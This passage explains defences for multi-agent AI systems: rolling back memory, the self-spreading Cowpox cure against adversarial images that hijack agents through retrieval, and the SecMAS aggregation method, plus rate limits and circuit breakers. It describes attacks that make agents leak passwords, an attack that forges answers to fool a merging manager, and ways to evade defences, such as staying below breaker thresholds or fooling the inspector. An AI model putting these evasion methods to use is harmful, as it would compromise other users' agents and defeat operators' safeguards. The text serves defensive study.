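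Rollback restores an agent's memory to a saved copy from before the infection. It works best when the operator restores every agent at once, because a restored agent can otherwise catch the image again from one that hasn't been restored. If the operator of a million agents misses one in a thousand, a perfect image is back in half of all the agents after 17 rounds. The operator must also know when the infection began, and every agent loses the legitimate work it has done since then.

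### Cowpox, a cure that spreads

Someone who runs only a few of the agents can't roll back the rest. Wu and colleagues designed Cowpox for this situation. It counters the adversarial image through the same mechanism the image uses to spread.

The defender equips a few agents with the inspector described above. When one of them finds a suspicious reply, it takes the image that caused it and creates a cure. In one version, a program optimises the adversarial image further so that the retrieval module ranks it even higher, which also stops the image from controlling the model's answers. In the other, the program starts from a harmless picture and raises its rank. Infected agents then retrieve the cure instead of the adversarial image and send the cure to others. An agent that receives the cure before the adversarial image is protected for as long as it keeps the cure.

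Wu and colleagues proved that the infection dies out if the cure converts infected agents faster than the adversarial image converts cured ones. They tested the cure with four Cowpox agents among 128, using two border widths and two per-pixel budgets. The table gives the range of results across these tests and both versions of the cure.

| Share of agents | Without Cowpox | With Cowpox |
|---|---|---|
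| Infected in round 32 | 81–91% | 51–64% |
| Infected in round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
| Infected at the peak | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Ever infected by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

Cowpox cures infections much more than it prevents them. It nearly cleared the infection by round 50, but most agents had been infected by then, because no cure can be made until the infectious image reaches one of the four Cowpox agents and the inspector detects it. With 16 Cowpox agents, the peak infection rate fell to about 40%. Curing an agent 20 rounds later does little good if one round of harmful behaviour is enough to leak a password.

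The inspector's errors matter less here than in a filter on every message. Only a few agents use it, so false alarms are rare, and these agents usually receive the adversarial image several times, which gives the inspector more than one chance to detect it. Smaller albums lowered the peak infection rate but raised the share of agents that were ever infected, because the cure also dropped out of agents' memory and left them vulnerable again.

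Wu and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker by optimising a cure into a new adversarial image and releasing it in round 65. The second outbreak peaked much lower than the first. They argue that defenders have a built-in advantage because a cure only has to rank highly, while an adversarial image must also control what the model says. That seems right about whether a cure exists, but it doesn't address how quickly one arrives. An attacker could release a new image every few rounds, and each could spread until a cure arrived. The test also didn't include attacks on the inspector, though an attacker might do better by making the harmful replies look innocent.

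Cowpox has side effects. Agents tended to retrieve the same one or two cures, which could make their conversations monotonous. The cure is also a self-spreading image that enters other people's agents without the owners' consent, and anyone with a Cowpox agent could misuse that access. All the tests used one model and the chat system from *Agent Smith*. If agents used different retrieval encoders, the cure would also have to transfer between those encoders.

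### Stopping a cascade

To limit a cascade, defenders try to reduce the number of models that rely on each output or the chance that a wrong output causes another error. One way is to ask several agents and choose more carefully among their answers. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) first built an attack on systems in which a manager merges several agents' answers. One language model writes malicious answers, a copy of the manager merges them with honest ones, and another model explains what went wrong so that the first can try again. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against existing ways of merging answers.

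The SecMAS defence converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the answer most similar to a large enough group of the others. If the group is too small, attackers can get their answer picked by sending identical copies. Suppose three honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and two attackers send identical answers with a similarity of 0.3 to the honest ones. If the score counts only the closest other answer, the attackers' answers score 1.0 and the honest ones 0.9. If it averages the two closest, the attackers' answers score 0.65 and the honest ones still score 0.9.

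SecMAS withstood every attack in the researchers' tests, including versions of their own attack adapted to it, and was about as useful as other methods when there was no attack. But it works only if most of the agents are honest and give similar answers. If all the agents read the same adversarial document, the honest ones may make the same mistake, and SecMAS will then choose their wrong answer. Checking whether answers have similar meanings may also miss a single wrong digit in a payment.

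Independent sensors avoid some of this, because one altered input doesn't reach them all. Suppose an altered stop sign fools a car's camera 60% of the time, and the car's map independently lacks that sign 5% of the time. If the car stops when either source shows a sign, it misses the sign only 3% of the time. This rule also causes more false stops, since an error in either source is enough to trigger one. Requiring both sources to show a sign would reduce false stops but let an attacker hide a sign by fooling the camera alone.

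Rate limits cap how often an agent can act or send messages. In a chain of models, a limit may only delay an error, which helps if someone uses the delay to check for it. For self-copying content, a limit can stop the spread if agents' memory also expires after a period of time. Suppose an agent keeps an image for a day on average, and each image it sends infects the recipient 60% of the time. If it can send one image a day, each carrier infects 0.6 others on average and the outbreak dies out. At two a day, each carrier infects 1.2 others and the outbreak grows. A limit of one image a day would also stop a lot of ordinary work.

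A circuit breaker halts the system when something unusual happens, as the five-second pause did in the 2010 flash crash. How quickly the breaker acts matters more than its exact trigger. Suppose the number of new errors per ten-second step grows by half each step, and the breaker trips when that number reaches ten, after about a minute. If the breaker must wait another minute for a person to confirm, there will be more than 110 new errors per step when the system stops.

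An attacker who knows a circuit breaker's threshold can keep each action below it, or trip the breaker on purpose to shut the system down. Stopping only the affected agents limits the disruption, if the operator can identify them. Stopping is also unsafe in some systems. A trading program can pause for five seconds, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction may be hit.
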